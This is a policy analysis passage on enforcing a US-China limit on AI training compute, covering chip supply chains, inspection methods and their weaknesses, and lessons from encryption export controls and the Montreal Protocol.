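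Foreign governments can still pressure China through chips, but this is getting harder. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports research showing that China is more exposed than the US to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. Huawei can replace Nvidia as a designer much more easily than Chinese factories can replace ASML's machines. Experts disagree about how far behind those factories are. Ansari cites one assessment that they are generations behind in key areas and another that some Chinese chips are close to recent Western designs. He also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

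### Could the US and China enforce a joint limit?

No authority stands above both governments, so each would obey a joint limit only if it expected the other to notice cheating and respond. This would be a horizontal check in Khan and Roy's sense, between two states that can seriously damage each other.

#### What inspectors would count

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for governments to pause all training above a set number of operations. Experts would revise the limit as new methods achieved the same results with less computation. The paper also discusses limiting a cluster's speed, which is easier to check from outside.

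A cluster rated at 10^20 operations a second has about 100,000 chips, enough to reach the American states' threshold in 29 days. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the site would use 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A cluster a tenth of the size would use 14 megawatts, as many ordinary data centres do, and could do the same training in under ten months. Limits on cluster speed would therefore have to be quite low, or come with checks on activity at smaller sites.

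A government could also spread training over many sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest of these is about a hundredth of Ergo's size, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models.

#### Who would inspect, and with what

Both countries already admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they would probably accept an international body more readily than teams from the rival state. Inspectors could count the chips at a site and compare the total with sales records and electricity use. To learn what the chips were computing, they would need access to secret code and data, or checks built into the chips.

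The ratings below are Ansari's, while some of the ways to cheat are inferences.

| Check | What it could establish | Readiness | How a government might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat monitoring | That a large data centre exists | Usable now | Claim that the site does other work |
| Visits to data centres | That the chips match the declaration | Usable now | Keep an undeclared site |
| Chip registry | Who received each chip | Near-term | Make chips in a secret factory |
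| Location messages | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Disconnect the chip |
| Secure record of a chip's work | Which program ran | Needs research | Exploit flaws in the secure area |
| Replaying samples of training | That the declared run took place | Needs research | Hide a second run elsewhere |
| Remote off-switch | Stops unlicensed use | Needs research | Disable the switch |

The checks that could show what a chip has been doing are the least ready. Secure records, for example, don't yet work across many AI chips at once, and frontier training uses tens of thousands. Off-switches also raise a political problem, because neither China nor the US would want the other to be able to shut down its data centres. One proposal would require several governments to agree before a chip could run, but nobody has built a prototype.

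A state with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protections on any single chip. Ansari argues that this matters less than it seems, because altering thousands of chips that way is impractical and inspectors need only find signs of tampering. A hidden flaw in a chip's design is the greater danger, because every copy would have it. As China uses more Huawei chips, inspectors would have to check Chinese designs and factories as well as Nvidia's.

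#### What each side would gain by cheating

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it would give up more under a limit but could resume training faster if the agreement collapsed. It might be tempted to protect its lead with a secret government project. China could catch up legally, and might then be tempted to go further. Chinese companies own the equivalent of about a million H100s, ten times as many as the larger cluster needs.

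Suppose one side secretly uses the smaller cluster for ten months, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month. The chance that they find it within the ten months is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. That might deter a government that would lose a lot if the agreement collapsed. But if the only response were for the other side to resume training, the cheater would keep whatever lead it had gained. If AI had automated much of AI research by then, even a lead of a few months could be worth the risk.

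With current tools, the two countries could probably enforce a limit on very large clusters if both wanted to. A limit on research methods or on publishing dangerous weights would be much harder to check, and even a single leak could not be undone.

### How encryption controls gave way

The US government has tried to contain software before. Until the 1990s, its arms-export rules covered strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. In 1995, a French researcher broke a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values, in eight days by trying possible values with his institutions' spare computing power.

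Large companies obeyed. Netscape offered its web browser with strong encryption in the United States and weaker encryption abroad. But Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with strong encryption that Phil Zimmermann wrote in 1991, spread overseas. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 21*, recounts that the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally carry across a border.

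Courts also ruled against the controls. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing.

Business pressure probably mattered more than the lawsuits. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products in 1999, so American companies were losing sales without keeping encryption from anyone determined to have it. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption too. In Khan's terms, the rule hurt a powerful and growing group, and the government gained less and less by defending it. The weak keys also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted them, which let attackers read supposedly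 secure traffic.

Published weights spread as PGP did, and foreign open models are like those 805 products. But training a frontier model takes a huge cluster, whereas one programmer could write PGP on a personal computer, so a government has a chance to act before the model exists that it never had with encryption. Saunders adds that no court has ruled that model weights are protected speech, so Washington may also have a stronger legal position.

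### How the Montreal Protocol held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been far more successful. It limited and later banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

Most of the powerful companies could accept the treaty. A few chemical companies dominated CFC production, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. Countries also had more to gain by joining than by staying out, because the treaty restricted CFC trade with non-members and a fund paid for by rich members helped poorer ones convert their factories.

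Some producers still cheated. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012 than in the decade before. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-profit, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and destroyed illegal production sites, and by 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level.

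The outside evidence worked because the violators were small companies that Beijing could easily overpower and had no reason to protect. In a dispute over AI, the violator might be a national champion or the government itself. The first public report also came about six years after emissions rose, and in that time a secret AI project could have trained several generations of models. Apart from heat, training releases nothing into the air that a neighbouring country can measure.

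Few companies make AI chips, as was true of CFCs, but AI developers, unlike CFC makers, would have no substitute to sell if a treaty stopped them from building better models. They could keep selling their existing models, which would protect their present income but not the growth their investors have paid for. Governments could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule by supplying advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections. That offer would appeal to the Gulf states, which depend on American chips, but it will appeal less to China each year as Huawei's output grows.
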